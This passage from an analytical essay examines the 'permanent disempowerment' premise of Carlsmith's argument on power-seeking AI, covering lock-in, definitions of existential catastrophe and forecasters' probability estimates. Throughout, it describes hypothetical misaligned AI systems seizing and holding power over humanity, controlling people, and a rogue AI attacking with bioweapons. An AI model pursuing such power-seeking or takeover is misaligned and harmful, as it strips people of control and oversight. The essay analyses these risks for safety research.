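Writers on lock-in usually mean something more specific than what the fifth premise describes. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, includes one by Riedel in which values become locked in when a single decision-making agency with stable values has the highest authority in the world. Under another definition, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, which resembles the odds reading of "permanently".

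*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in from a given time if people could not have predicted before then how it would turn out, but the range of likely results is much smaller afterwards. MacAskill points out that on this definition the feature doesn't have to stay constant. A civilisation could be locked in to an endless cycle of booms and busts. He also wants the concept to include rulers who could change course but won't. A definition that required change to be impossible would leave them out.

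The fifth premise requires only that humans remain without power. AI systems could repeatedly overthrow one another, change goals, and split into warring states, and none of this would make the premise false unless people regained power. Locking in one ruler's values would keep humans out of power if those values required it, but humans could stay disempowered without it. Someone who argues that AI rule would be unstable therefore still has to explain why instability would help people regain power.

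### Ways that AI rule might end

Conflict among AI systems could help people regain power. A war could destroy the machines that kept people under control, or one side could offer people power in return for help. After the Second World War exhausted the European empires, most of their colonies in Asia and Africa became independent within about 30 years. But the colonies had large populations whose labour the empires wanted, and their soldiers had fought in the war. If people had nothing to offer either side in an AI war, neither side would have a reason to bargain with them.

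AI rule could also end if the systems' goals changed. Systems that keep learning might develop different goals, especially if their copies spent centuries doing different jobs. Few of the possible changes would give the systems the goal of putting people back in charge. More of them might leave the systems indifferent to ruling, and people could then take power without much opposition. MacAskill makes a related point about human dictators, who might later give up power or reflect on their values. He thinks dictators are less likely to reflect, though, because nobody can make them answer an opposing argument.

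AI systems might also depend on human labour. Bales notes that a system could be strong enough to seize power but still benefit from human work because it was weak in other ways. For example, it might be excellent at strategy but have poor robots. If people still repaired the power lines, a general strike could shut the system down within weeks, although the strikers would also lose electricity. People would have this leverage only until the system had better robots, so they would have to use it early.

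Each of these routes may look unlikely in any given year, but AI rulers would have to block all of them. If four independent routes each had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding every year, people would have a 50 percent chance of regaining power within about 173 years. But the same things that protect AI rule could also weaken the routes together. For example, an AI system that built reliable robots would no longer need human workers, and could use the robots to put down a revolt.

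Bales suggests that AI systems might also stop controlling people once they had passed through his Goldilocks zone and no longer needed people's labour or had to guard against their resistance, particularly if the systems' goals were narrow.

If an AI system that had taken over the world later withdrew, whether people regained power would depend on what it gave up. If it had taken over only to finish some limited project, it might leave governments, armies and laboratories to whoever wanted them. People would then have regained power, and the fifth premise would be false. But a system with larger goals might stop giving people orders while still deciding what happened to the rest of the Earth and to other planets. In Bales's terms, domination would have ended but disenfranchisement would have continued. People might hardly notice the difference for years, since the machines would have gone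 away in both cases.

Being useless to AI systems is also dangerous because, as Bales observes, the systems lose one reason not to harm people who have nothing to offer them. Even a system with no interest in controlling people might already have taken the land or energy they needed to rebuild. The argument that AI rule would be temporary is therefore strongest for systems with narrow goals, which also have the least reason to take over the world.

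### Attempts to measure permanence

Anyone who wants forecasters to put a number on a permanent loss needs a definition they can apply. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, needed one when it brought together 22 generalist forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* announced what came of it. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that one of two things would begin before 2100 and continue without a break for at least a million years:

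- the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars; or
- the human population is below 1 million.

The economic limit, $1 trillion a year, is about 1 percent of the world's output in 2022. The definition excludes the 500-year rule because it requires a collapse to last a million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. This requirement is extremely demanding. For a collapse to have an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly chance of recovery would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. The collapse must also be continuous, so a single year of output above $1 trillion in the year 900,000 would disqualify an economic collapse, unless the population was also below its limit.

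The larger problem for the fifth premise is that these tests measure collapse rather than who has power. AI systems might run an economy a thousand times larger than today's while 8 billion people had no influence over anything important. If that never ended, it would be permanent disempowerment, but the civilisation would pass both tests as healthy. Conversely, a few hundred thousand people could survive a nuclear war and govern themselves for a million years without any AI systems. That would count as an unrecoverable collapse, even though humans would still hold all the power.

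In a later survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler measure. It asked experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people. Researchers could settle this question soon after the event by counting the dead. But a death toll doesn't show whether humanity lost power or whether the loss was permanent. The Black Death killed much more than 10 percent of Europe's population, and human institutions recovered.

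Sienicki and Sienicki keep the focus on power but give up on exact numbers. Alongside their score from 0 to 1 for people's present influence, they use *Q*, the probability that people will keep their influence or eventually get it back after some dangerous process involving AI has begun. So:

P(permanent loss of human influence | dangerous process) = 1 − Q

The two quantities can be very different. In 1942 the people of German-occupied Norway had little say in how they were governed but a good chance of regaining it. People in a rich society that is slowly handing every decision to machines might have plenty of influence today but a poor chance of keeping it. Measuring only present influence would make occupied Norway look like the more hopeless case. Estimating *Q* is the hard part, however, and the paper gives no method for doing so.

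### Judging permanence by 2070

Carlsmith chose the 2070 date so that readers could live to check his claims. They could see the fifth premise proved false, for example if AI systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage but humans were still in charge in 2070. But they could not fully confirm it. If AI systems were in charge in 2070, people would know that they had lost power but not that they would never get it back, and if everyone were dead, no one would be left to check.

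The premise still has meaning. A biologist can reasonably say that a species disappeared for good in 1900 without waiting forever. But the biologist knows why extinct animals don't return, whereas people under AI rule would have to work out why their recovery was impossible or very unlikely. Failing to recover by a particular date wouldn't prove that they never would, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about collapsed civilisations.

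A forecast of the fifth premise therefore combines two judgements:

P(permanent loss) = P(humans lose power by 2070) × P(they never regain it | they have lost it)

In 2021, Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a 40 percent probability, conditional on the first four. That could mean a 50 percent chance that people lose power and an 80 percent chance that they never recover it if they do, or the reverse. In explaining the number, he discusses whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, but not whether people might later reverse it. He seems to assume that a complete loss would last. He may well be right, but this leaves no obvious place in his estimate for evidence about recovery.

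The choice of reading can also change the estimate, so two forecasters who agree about everything that might happen could still report very different numbers. Suppose both think there is a 20 percent chance that AI systems will rule the world in 2070. In half of those cases people would have a 2 percent chance of ever regaining power, and in the other half a 60 percent chance. On the outcome reading, the probability of a permanent loss is 20 percent × (half of 98 percent + half of 40 percent), or about 14 percent. On the odds reading, it is 10 percent if a loss counts as permanent when the chance of recovery is below 5 percent, and zero if the limit is 1 percent.

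Carlsmith says that he hasn't made his premises precise enough for a prediction market, and warns that very precise versions could leave out relevant scenarios, as the million-year definition does. He thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than some of the separate premises, but the word "permanent" seems just as ambiguous in the overall claim, where it has the same three readings.

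The 2070 deadline is ambiguous too. AI systems might take over in 2065 but remain fragile until 2090, when they build robots that can replace human workers. If they then rule forever, humans lost power before 2070, but the loss became irreversible only later. This satisfies the premise on the outcome reading, because the loss began in time and never ended. On the means and odds readings, the loss wasn't yet permanent in 2070. People might instead lose their last real chance of preventing a takeover in 2068, while still running every government, and lose power in 2075. The premise would then be false because humans still had power in 2070, even though the future was more or less settled by then.

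The deadline set for a forecast may affect the estimated risk. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares his own estimates with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent probability to all six premises being true by 2070. They also gave a 40 percent chance to AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 percent chance to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, more than twice the figure for 2070. The questions weren't identical, so the later deadline may not explain all of the difference.

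If AI systems were in charge in 2070, the most useful evidence of whether their rule would be permanent would be how their position was changing. An observer could check whether the systems still needed human workers, whether any army or factory remained outside their control, and whether each revolt came closer to success than the last. A regime that had survived for 30 years but had more trouble keeping power each decade might be less likely to last than a two-year-old regime that had just replaced its last human engineer.

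## Why the argument needs permanence

The fifth premise is much harder to believe because it requires the loss of power to be permanent. That requirement comes from the sixth premise, that the loss would be an existential catastrophe. Whether a temporary loss could ever be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the term means.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". Only risks at the far end of both scales are existential.

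His earlier paper *Existential risks* (2002) gives examples of the worst kind of harm to a single person, including death, permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment. A prisoner serving ten years has suffered a terrible loss but can plan for life after release.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's looser definition, a drastic drop in the value of civilisation's realistic futures, doesn't mention permanence, and he lets readers substitute their own. But the future could be very long, and temporary disempowerment would probably not ruin most of it.

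*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares four definitions of the term. Greaves finds the simplest, premature extinction, too narrow because it leaves out cases such as a totalitarian regime that never ends. The second is the loss of a large fraction of the value humanity's future would have had. On this definition, nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the takeover might be brief.

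The third way, which she prefers, uses expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if:

(expected value without the event) − (expected value with it) > α × (expected value that immediate extinction would destroy)

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent, though she thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

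The fourth way, like Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, relies on the concept of humanity's potential. Greaves shares Carlsmith's worry that very good futures remain possible even under a secure regime, and she concludes that the concept works only if "potential" means expected value.

Greaves tests definitions of existential catastrophe on a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The same reasoning applies to AI rulers. Suppose a future run by humans would be worth 100, extinction 0, and permanent AI rule 5. If people have a 1 percent chance of regaining power soon enough to save nearly everything, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The takeover has destroyed about 94 percent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. She would describe the escape as an "existential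 eucatastrophe", an event about as good as the takeover was bad.

A loss of power can therefore count as a catastrophe without being certain to last. With these numbers, the takeover stops counting as one once people's chance of recovery is above about 5 percent if α is 90 percent, or above about 47 percent if α is 50 percent.

Greaves also answers the problem of bad news, which Carlsmith left unresolved. In her example, people hope to overthrow a dictatorship, not knowing that AI technology has made it impossible to remove. If they found out, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, but the discovery would have done no damage. She therefore prefers to count only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal, which makes the takeover the catastrophe rather than the discovery.

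### From the fifth premise to the sixth

Carlsmith doesn't set out the step between the two premises in full. It could go like this:

1. Misaligned AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
2. If humans had kept their power, the future would probably have been very valuable.
3. A future run by these AI systems would probably be worth far less.
4. Humans never regain the power to improve it, and the AI systems are unlikely to improve it enough themselves.
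5. The takeover therefore drastically reduces the value of the future, which makes it an existential catastrophe.

The first line is the fifth premise. The second and third are judgements about what humans and AI systems would do with power, and someone could reject either while accepting that the takeover would be permanent. Permanence supports the fourth line, because humans who regained power after a few generations could start to improve things, however badly the AI systems had ruled.

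Removing each condition from the fifth premise in turn shows which of them this inference needs.

| Condition removed | What the fifth premise would then claim | Does the sixth premise still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | Nearly everyone loses power for some period | Not unless the period does enormous or lasting damage |
| Nearly all | Some people lose power for ever | Not if the others can still shape civilisation |
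| Disempowering | Nearly everyone suffers some permanent harm | Only if the harm is enormous |
| In aggregate | One system's power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | Yes |

If AI systems kept control of a single country of 50 million people forever, the other 99 percent of humanity could still cure diseases, reform their governments and settle other planets. Removing only the tilde from "~all of humanity" would make the fifth premise harder to satisfy, but the sixth would still follow.

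If the premise did not require disempowerment, fairly minor harms could satisfy it. For example, AI systems might hide in the world's power grids and steal 2 percent of the electricity forever. Everyone would be slightly poorer, but people would still decide what to do with the other 98 percent. They would also keep looking for ways to stop the theft, so there would be less reason to expect it to last.

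Unlike permanence, aggregation isn't needed for the sixth premise, because a future run by one misaligned system could be as bad as one run by ten thousand.

### Two hundred years out of a million

A simple calculation shows how much permanence can matter. As an illustration, suppose that civilisation would otherwise last a million years and produce the same amount of value in each of them. AI systems then take over, and nothing of value happens while they rule. If they fall after 200 years and everything returns to normal, the loss is:

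200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02%

The AI systems would have to rule for 10,000 years to destroy 1 percent of the value, and for 500,000 years to destroy half. If they never lost power, they could destroy nearly all of it.

Humanity's future may be far longer than a million years. Bostrom follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in supposing that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people could live on it at any one time, for about a century each, there could be 10 million billion more human lives. Two hundred years of AI rule would then take up 0.00002 percent of that time. But someone who expects humanity to die out within 400 years for some unrelated reason should think that 200 years of AI rule would take up at least half of humanity's future. The case for requiring permanence is therefore weaker for people who don't expect civilisation to last long.

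In one sense every loss is permanent, because nobody gets the 200 years back. To deal with this, Greaves suggests in a footnote looking at the future from each later date onwards and checking whether a large fraction of its value is still missing. It always is after a permanent takeover, but not after a temporary one, provided things return to normal.

### Temporary rule with permanent effects

Even if AI systems ruled for only 200 years, things might not return to normal afterwards, because the systems could make decisions in that time that nobody could later reverse. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that events other than existential catastrophes can have effects that last for astronomical lengths of time. Their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, suggests that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become locked in during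 the coming century. The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar point in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), where he wrote that existential risks are only one part of a much broader class of things that may affect humanity's long-term potential.

To include such effects in the calculation, let *T* be the number of years civilisation would have lasted, *t* the length of AI rule, *q* the value of each year under AI rule compared with a normal year, and *d* the fraction of value missing from every year after it ends. The share of the future's value that humanity loses is:

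loss = [(1 − q) × t + d × (T − t)] ÷ T

With *T* at a million years:

| Length of AI rule | Value of each year under it (*q*) | Lasting damage afterwards (*d*) | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0% | none | 0.02% |
| 200 years | 0% | 10% | about 10% |
| 200 years | 0% | 60% | about 60% |
| For ever | 5% | does not apply | 95% |
| For ever | 60% | does not apply | 40% |

The 200-year rule in the third row does more harm than the permanent rule in the last row because it leaves lasting damage of 10 percent. That damage is about 500 times as great as the harm done during the 200 years.

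Some lasting effects, such as AI systems' continued hold on the rest of the galaxy, would mean that AI rule hadn't completely ended. The case is harder when no AI system has any power left. One of the mechanisms MacAskill lists in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* is the widespread design of new beings. Suppose AI rulers alter every child's genes for 200 years, so that people become docile and incurious, and then the rulers' hardware fails. The survivors' descendants run their own affairs, but for the next million years none of them wants to learn or to build anything better.

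The fifth premise would be false in this world, since humans regained power. But the takeover might have destroyed most of the future's value, which would make it an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition. The sixth premise therefore depends on whether the takeover's effects are permanent, and permanent rule is one way to make them so.

It is still sensible for the fifth premise to require permanent disempowerment. While AI systems remain in charge, nobody else can reverse their decisions, so one explanation covers every kind of damage they do. Once they lose power, each kind of damage needs its own explanation of why it would last. People could repeal a bad law the next day and might replant a forest within a century. Even the docile population might recover if natural selection favoured curious children. Forethought counts a lasting effect only if it depends on how events went,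 lasts about as long as extinction would, and has predictable consequences for the future's value.

If the fifth premise covered every lasting effect, it would also no longer be a claim about who has power. A forecaster would need to judge how much value each possible law, technology or genetic change would destroy, which is the subject of the sixth premise. Carlsmith accepts that his narrower version leaves out some catastrophes, and says that estimates based on his premises are lower bounds on the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

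How much they leave out depends on how common middling futures are. MacAskill and Assadi argue against Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They think focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but they find the arguments that futures divide this way inadequate. If they are right, a temporary takeover could permanently reduce the value of the future by 10 or 30 percent. That loss would be vast, but too small to count as an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's suggested limits.

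A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* finds a weaker form of the either-or view more plausible. The commenter suspects that most harmful things that could become locked in would leave less than 10 percent of the value the future would otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes. If so, a temporary takeover that locked in something harmful would usually be as bad as a permanent one, but the fifth premise would not cover it. This disagreement is unlikely to end soon because nobody has good evidence about how the value of such distant futures is distributed.

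### Losses that are terrible but not existential

Excluding temporary losses of power can sound callous. If AI systems oppressed everyone for 200 years and births continued at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, 26 billion people would be born under AI rule, and most of them would live under it their whole lives. An illustration in which all of this comes to 0.02 percent shows how large the future might be, but it doesn't show that these people matter less than anyone else.

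Parfit's best-known example has the same structure. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for a billion years. On this view, even a war that killed nearly 8 billion people might not be an existential catastrophe.

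Readers can use the term without sharing Parfit's priorities. Carlsmith uses it to pick out events that people who care about the long-term future should be extremely concerned to prevent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may have almost as much reason to fear a takeover that lasts a century as one that never ends, so for them permanence is a poor guide to which AI disasters matter most.

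A brief event could in principle be bad enough to outweigh the future. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and keeps them in constant torture, with things returning to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value by as much as extinction would, so it would be an existential catastrophe on her preferred definition. She considers requiring permanence to exclude the case, mainly because the case is unrealistic and would distract from the real dangers. The illustration above assumes that life under AI rule is worth nothing. If life there were far worse than nothing, the losses in the illustration would have to be much larger.

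### Whether permanent AI rule must be a catastrophe

Even a permanent loss of power might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the sixth premise a 95 percent probability if the other five are true, though he says he hasn't thought about it very much. He mentions several reasons for optimism but doesn't examine them closely.

Carlsmith rejects the optimistic argument that highly intelligent systems might all come to want good things because they would recognise objectively right goals, if any exist, and act on them. If someone programs an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would only make it better at losing. He finds it harder to dismiss the idea that intelligent agents would learn to be considerate because they benefit from cooperation. But intelligent humans have often committed atrocities, and he thinks it would be unwise to rely on the benefits of cooperation to keep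 AI systems considerate once they were much more powerful than people.

AI systems might also have good lives themselves. If they were conscious and happy, or got what they wanted, a future full of them could be very valuable even if humans had no say in it. None of the usual definitions rules this out. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord intends "humanity" to include its descendants, which need not belong to our species. Bostrom uses "humanity" for intelligent life that originated on Earth, and AI systems could arguably qualify. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent beings capable of feeling replaced humans. Even AI systems that felt nothing might create many other beings with good lives.

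This gives some reason for optimism, but it requires a lot of luck. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If the AI systems in charge were not conscious and created no conscious beings, they could fill the galaxy with factories and computers without making anyone's life better.

The last of these grounds is partial alignment. Training might fail to give AI systems the right goals but still give them some concern for what people value. The size of the loss then depends on how their future compares with the one humans would have made. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and humans would have achieved 40 on average. If AI systems achieve 30, a quarter of what humans would have achieved is lost, which is a great loss but probably not a drastic one. If they achieve 1, 97.5 percent is lost. The comparison also depends on which humans lose power. Bales notes that a cruel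 dictator losing control of society is different from the loss of democratic control, and he leaves open whether some kinds of human disempowerment might be desirable.

Thorstad lists further reasons why someone might reject the sixth premise by denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. Perhaps adding happy people to the world doesn't make it better, perhaps our descendants would suffer, or perhaps the beings that replaced them would be wiser and more numerous. But AI systems could disempower people without killing them, and someone who sees nothing wrong with an empty future can still object to one in which billions of people live under rulers who care nothing for them. Greaves expects that many people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad would still put a totalitarian takeover in the worst class of disasters.

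Carlsmith objects mainly to the disempowerment being unintentional, a transfer of power that people haven't chosen. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule the AI systems they build. Such systems may deserve moral concern, and might one day have just claims to political rights.

An unplanned AI takeover is less likely to turn out well than a handover that humans chose. The lack of a choice doesn't by itself make the future worse, since the same AI systems would do the same things either way. But people who planned a handover could study the systems first, test them in minor roles, and refuse if they didn't like what they found. In an unplanned takeover, the systems in charge would be the ones whose training had gone wrong, and nobody would have chosen their goals. Permanence makes this worse because humans who lose power for good in 2065 can't take it back if the result is bad,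 whereas humans who keep power for now can still hand it over in 2200.

These considerations make the sixth premise likely but not certain. Someone who expects misalignment to be mild, or who thinks humans would have made poor use of the future, could put its probability well below 95 percent.

### A version that leaves out "permanently"

In an appendix, Carlsmith shortens the argument to three premises, partly because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers their combined probability. For example, someone who never gave a premise more than 90 percent could give six premises a combined probability of at most 53 percent, but three premises up to 73 percent.

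In the shorter version, he gives a 65 percent probability that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. If they are, he gives a 35 percent probability that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. This is lower than the 40 percent in the longer version because he is no longer assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. The third premise, that misaligned systems in use will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", covers everything else, and he gives it 20 percent if the first two are true. The result is:

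65% × 35% × 20% = 4.55%, or about 5%

The third premise defines its threshold by the result, so it doesn't need the words "permanently" or "nearly all", and it can cover cases that the original fifth premise misses. The AI rulers who made humanity docile and then fell would satisfy the third premise if the damage was great enough. So would systems that took over only part of the world but still ruined the future.

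But the argument still involves permanence, because permanence is part of what makes most such events catastrophic. Applying Bostrom's definition requires deciding whether the destruction of humanity's potential is permanent, while applying Greaves's requires estimating people's chances of recovery and choosing a value for α.

The shorter version can also hide what two people disagree about. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, but only a 25 percent chance that this would be catastrophic, because they would probably use their control well. Another thinks there is a 21 percent chance of permanent disempowerment and a 95 percent chance that it would be catastrophic. If both ignore other routes to catastrophe, they will each give the merged premise about a 20 percent chance and seem to agree. But if they learned that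 AI systems would certainly ruin any future they controlled, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 80 percent and the second's only to 21 percent.

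## How losses below the threshold are counted

The fifth premise is either true or false, so a loss of power just short of the threshold counts the same as no loss at all. AI systems might rule the world for 20 years and then lose power, or control a single country forever. Neither future adds to the probability of catastrophe that Carlsmith calculates, although both are far worse than one in which nobody builds a dangerous system.

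### Where the 5 percent comes from

Carlsmith gives each premise a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability), assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Probability that it and all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
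| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the second premise mostly because collections of specialised programs might do the work people want without planning or understanding power. He gives the third premise only 40 percent, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. On the fourth, he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to react, and he thinks companies would have strong reasons to avoid an accident on that scale.

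The fifth premise then divides the 13.5 percent in two:

- 13.52% × 40% = 5.41% for permanent disempowerment
- 13.52% × 60% = 8.11% for damage above a trillion dollars that stops short of it

By Carlsmith's estimates, a trillion-dollar AI failure is more likely than not to stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. The 8.1 percent probability for failures that stop short covers very different futures. In the mildest, AI systems wreck some ports and power stations before engineers disconnect the systems. Others include regional takeovers, truces that leave AI systems with a share of power, and AI rule over the whole world that ends after a few years. The final figure of about 5 percent includes none of these outcomes. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises, but that addition is for other routes to existential catastrophe, so it doesn't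 include them either.

He doesn't want readers to lean on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. The note from May 2022 that raises his overall estimate above 10 percent gives no new numbers for the separate premises. That leaves a gap, because very different amounts of smaller harm are compatible with the same total. Here are two ways of getting from 5 percent to 10:

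| | Premises 1 to 4 all true | Premise 5 | Harm that stops short | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 figures | 13.5% | 40% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Only premise 5 becomes more likely | 13.5% | 78% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Only premises 1 to 4 become more likely | 26.3% | 40% | 15.8% | 10% |

Carlsmith would now expect less harm below the threshold than he did in 2021 if only his estimate for the fifth premise changed, but about twice as much if his estimates for the first four changed.

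The same thing happens with the outside reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked for their own six probabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI and national security, put the overall risk at about 0.5 percent, and an anonymous reviewer put it at about 2 percent, four times as high. But Aschenbrenner gave only 20 percent to the fifth premise, that trillion-dollar failures would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while the anonymous reviewer gave it 90 percent. Aschenbrenner's numbers therefore imply a 4.2 percent chance of a huge failure that stays below the threshold, compared with 0.4 percent for the anonymous reviewer.

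### The superforecasters' numbers

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same six premises. Its final figures, from May 2023, are the medians of the forecasters' last answers.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 65% | 80% |
| Premise 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Premise 3 | 40% | 58% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 25% |
| Premise 5 | 40% | 5% |
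| Premise 6 | 95% | 40% |
| *Multiplied out:* | | |
| Trillion-dollar harm | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| of which stops short | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| of which reaches the threshold | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The probability of trillion-dollar harm is nearly the same in both columns, and the superforecasters give slightly more probability than Carlsmith to harm that stops short of permanent disempowerment. They differ mainly on what would follow such harm. Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe is about 25 times theirs. The fifth premise accounts for a factor of 8 in that difference, the sixth for a factor of 2.4, and the first four together for a factor of only 1.3.

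Multiplying medians is a rough method, because a forecaster with the median answer to one question may give an extreme answer to another. When Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, the median was 1 percent, five times the product. In an earlier round, in which 21 superforecasters worked alone, the median direct answer was 0.3 percent, lower than the product of about 0.9 percent. After discussion and with some new forecasters, the median for the fifth premise fell from 13.5 percent in the earlier round to 5 percent in the later one, and the median for the sixth fell from 76.5 percent to 40 percent.

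Some of the factor of 8 could come from reading the threshold differently. Suppose the superforecasters agreed with Carlsmith that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to a general loss of human power 40 percent of the time, but counted the loss as permanent only if recovery was practically impossible. If one loss in eight met that standard, their estimate would be 5 percent. The premise allows this stricter reading.

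But the superforecasters' other answers don't fit this explanation well. They also gave the fourth premise a much lower probability than Carlsmith did, and its threshold is a sum of money, which leaves far less room for interpretation. So they seem to have been more optimistic about AI failures in general. They gave only 40 percent to the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is even harder to reconcile with a strict reading. Anyone who counts only the most complete and secure takeovers as disempowerment should be especially confident that it would be catastrophic. A broader reading, which counts comfortable people with little influence as disempowered, would explain the 40 percent. But it would also make the fifth premise easier to satisfy, and they thought that premise very unlikely. No single reading explains both numbers, although Carlsmith points out that the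 sixth premise is largely a matter of ethics, so forecasters may have different values.

Different forecasters may have used different readings. In the first round, answers on the fifth premise ranged from 0 to 70 percent. One forecaster gave it 15 percent, gave the sixth premise 10 percent, and gave all six together 15 percent. If each answer assumes the earlier premises, the total can't be higher than the 10 percent for the sixth, so this forecaster may have treated the fifth premise as a plain prediction about the world. Another submitted two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, so "permanently" probably caused trouble too.

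Differences in how people read the question seem to explain only a small part of the gap, though the evidence is too weak to put a number on it. Separate forecasts of whether humans would lose power and whether they would later regain it would show much more, but the survey included neither. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

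### Whether huge failures can stop short

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that only a narrow range of abilities would let an AI system do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to end human power. He thinks Carlsmith assumes too wide a range. Soares expects the usefulness of thinking to rise sharply as its quality improves. He suggests that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for some task that 14-year-olds could do in the same time, and that AI development might cross that gap in a weekend.

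His rough estimates for the six premises are 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to about 69 percent. They imply a 73 percent chance of trillion-dollar harm, which includes a less than 4 percent chance of such harm that stops short of permanent disempowerment. By his estimates, one such failure in 20 stays below the threshold, compared with three in five by Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. He was less convinced that abilities arrive in jumps, since the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

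Soares also worries that every extra stage lowers the final probability, the same concern behind Carlsmith's three-premise version. Six stages at 50 percent each give only 1.6 percent, whatever the subject. He thinks later stages should get much more extreme probabilities, because whatever made the earlier ones come true probably still applies.

For example, suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, a trillion-dollar failure has a 90 percent chance of happening and, once it happens, a 90 percent chance of growing to the threshold. If AI is easy to control, both chances are 10 percent. Someone who forgot to update on the failure might average 90 and 10 and give the fifth premise 50 percent. But the failure would be strong evidence that AI is hard to control, raising that probability from 50 to 90 percent. The correct figure is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or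 82 percent.

Carlsmith answers that some predictions do need many separate things to go a certain way, such as winning the lottery and soon after being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubts that all his premises share a cause, since how easy it is to align AI has little to do with how well governments respond to accidents.

Soares's narrow range is a good objection if one system does all the damage. It is weaker against the fourth premise as Carlsmith wrote it, which adds up the damage from many systems. Ten thousand systems that each did $100 million of damage would reach a trillion dollars, even if none of them were close to being able to overpower humanity. Whether their gains could then add up to the threshold would depend on how quickly people reversed them. Neither reaching a trillion dollars of damage nor reaching the threshold would require a sudden jump in one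 system's abilities.

The exchange also includes an example of a disaster that would fall short of the fifth premise's threshold. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with biological weapons, but kills 50 million people before the world stops it by turning off the internet and destroying vast numbers of computers. He thinks this would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares accepts that it might change people's minds, but thinks events are unlikely to fall within so narrow a range.

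### Getting to 2070 without a catastrophe

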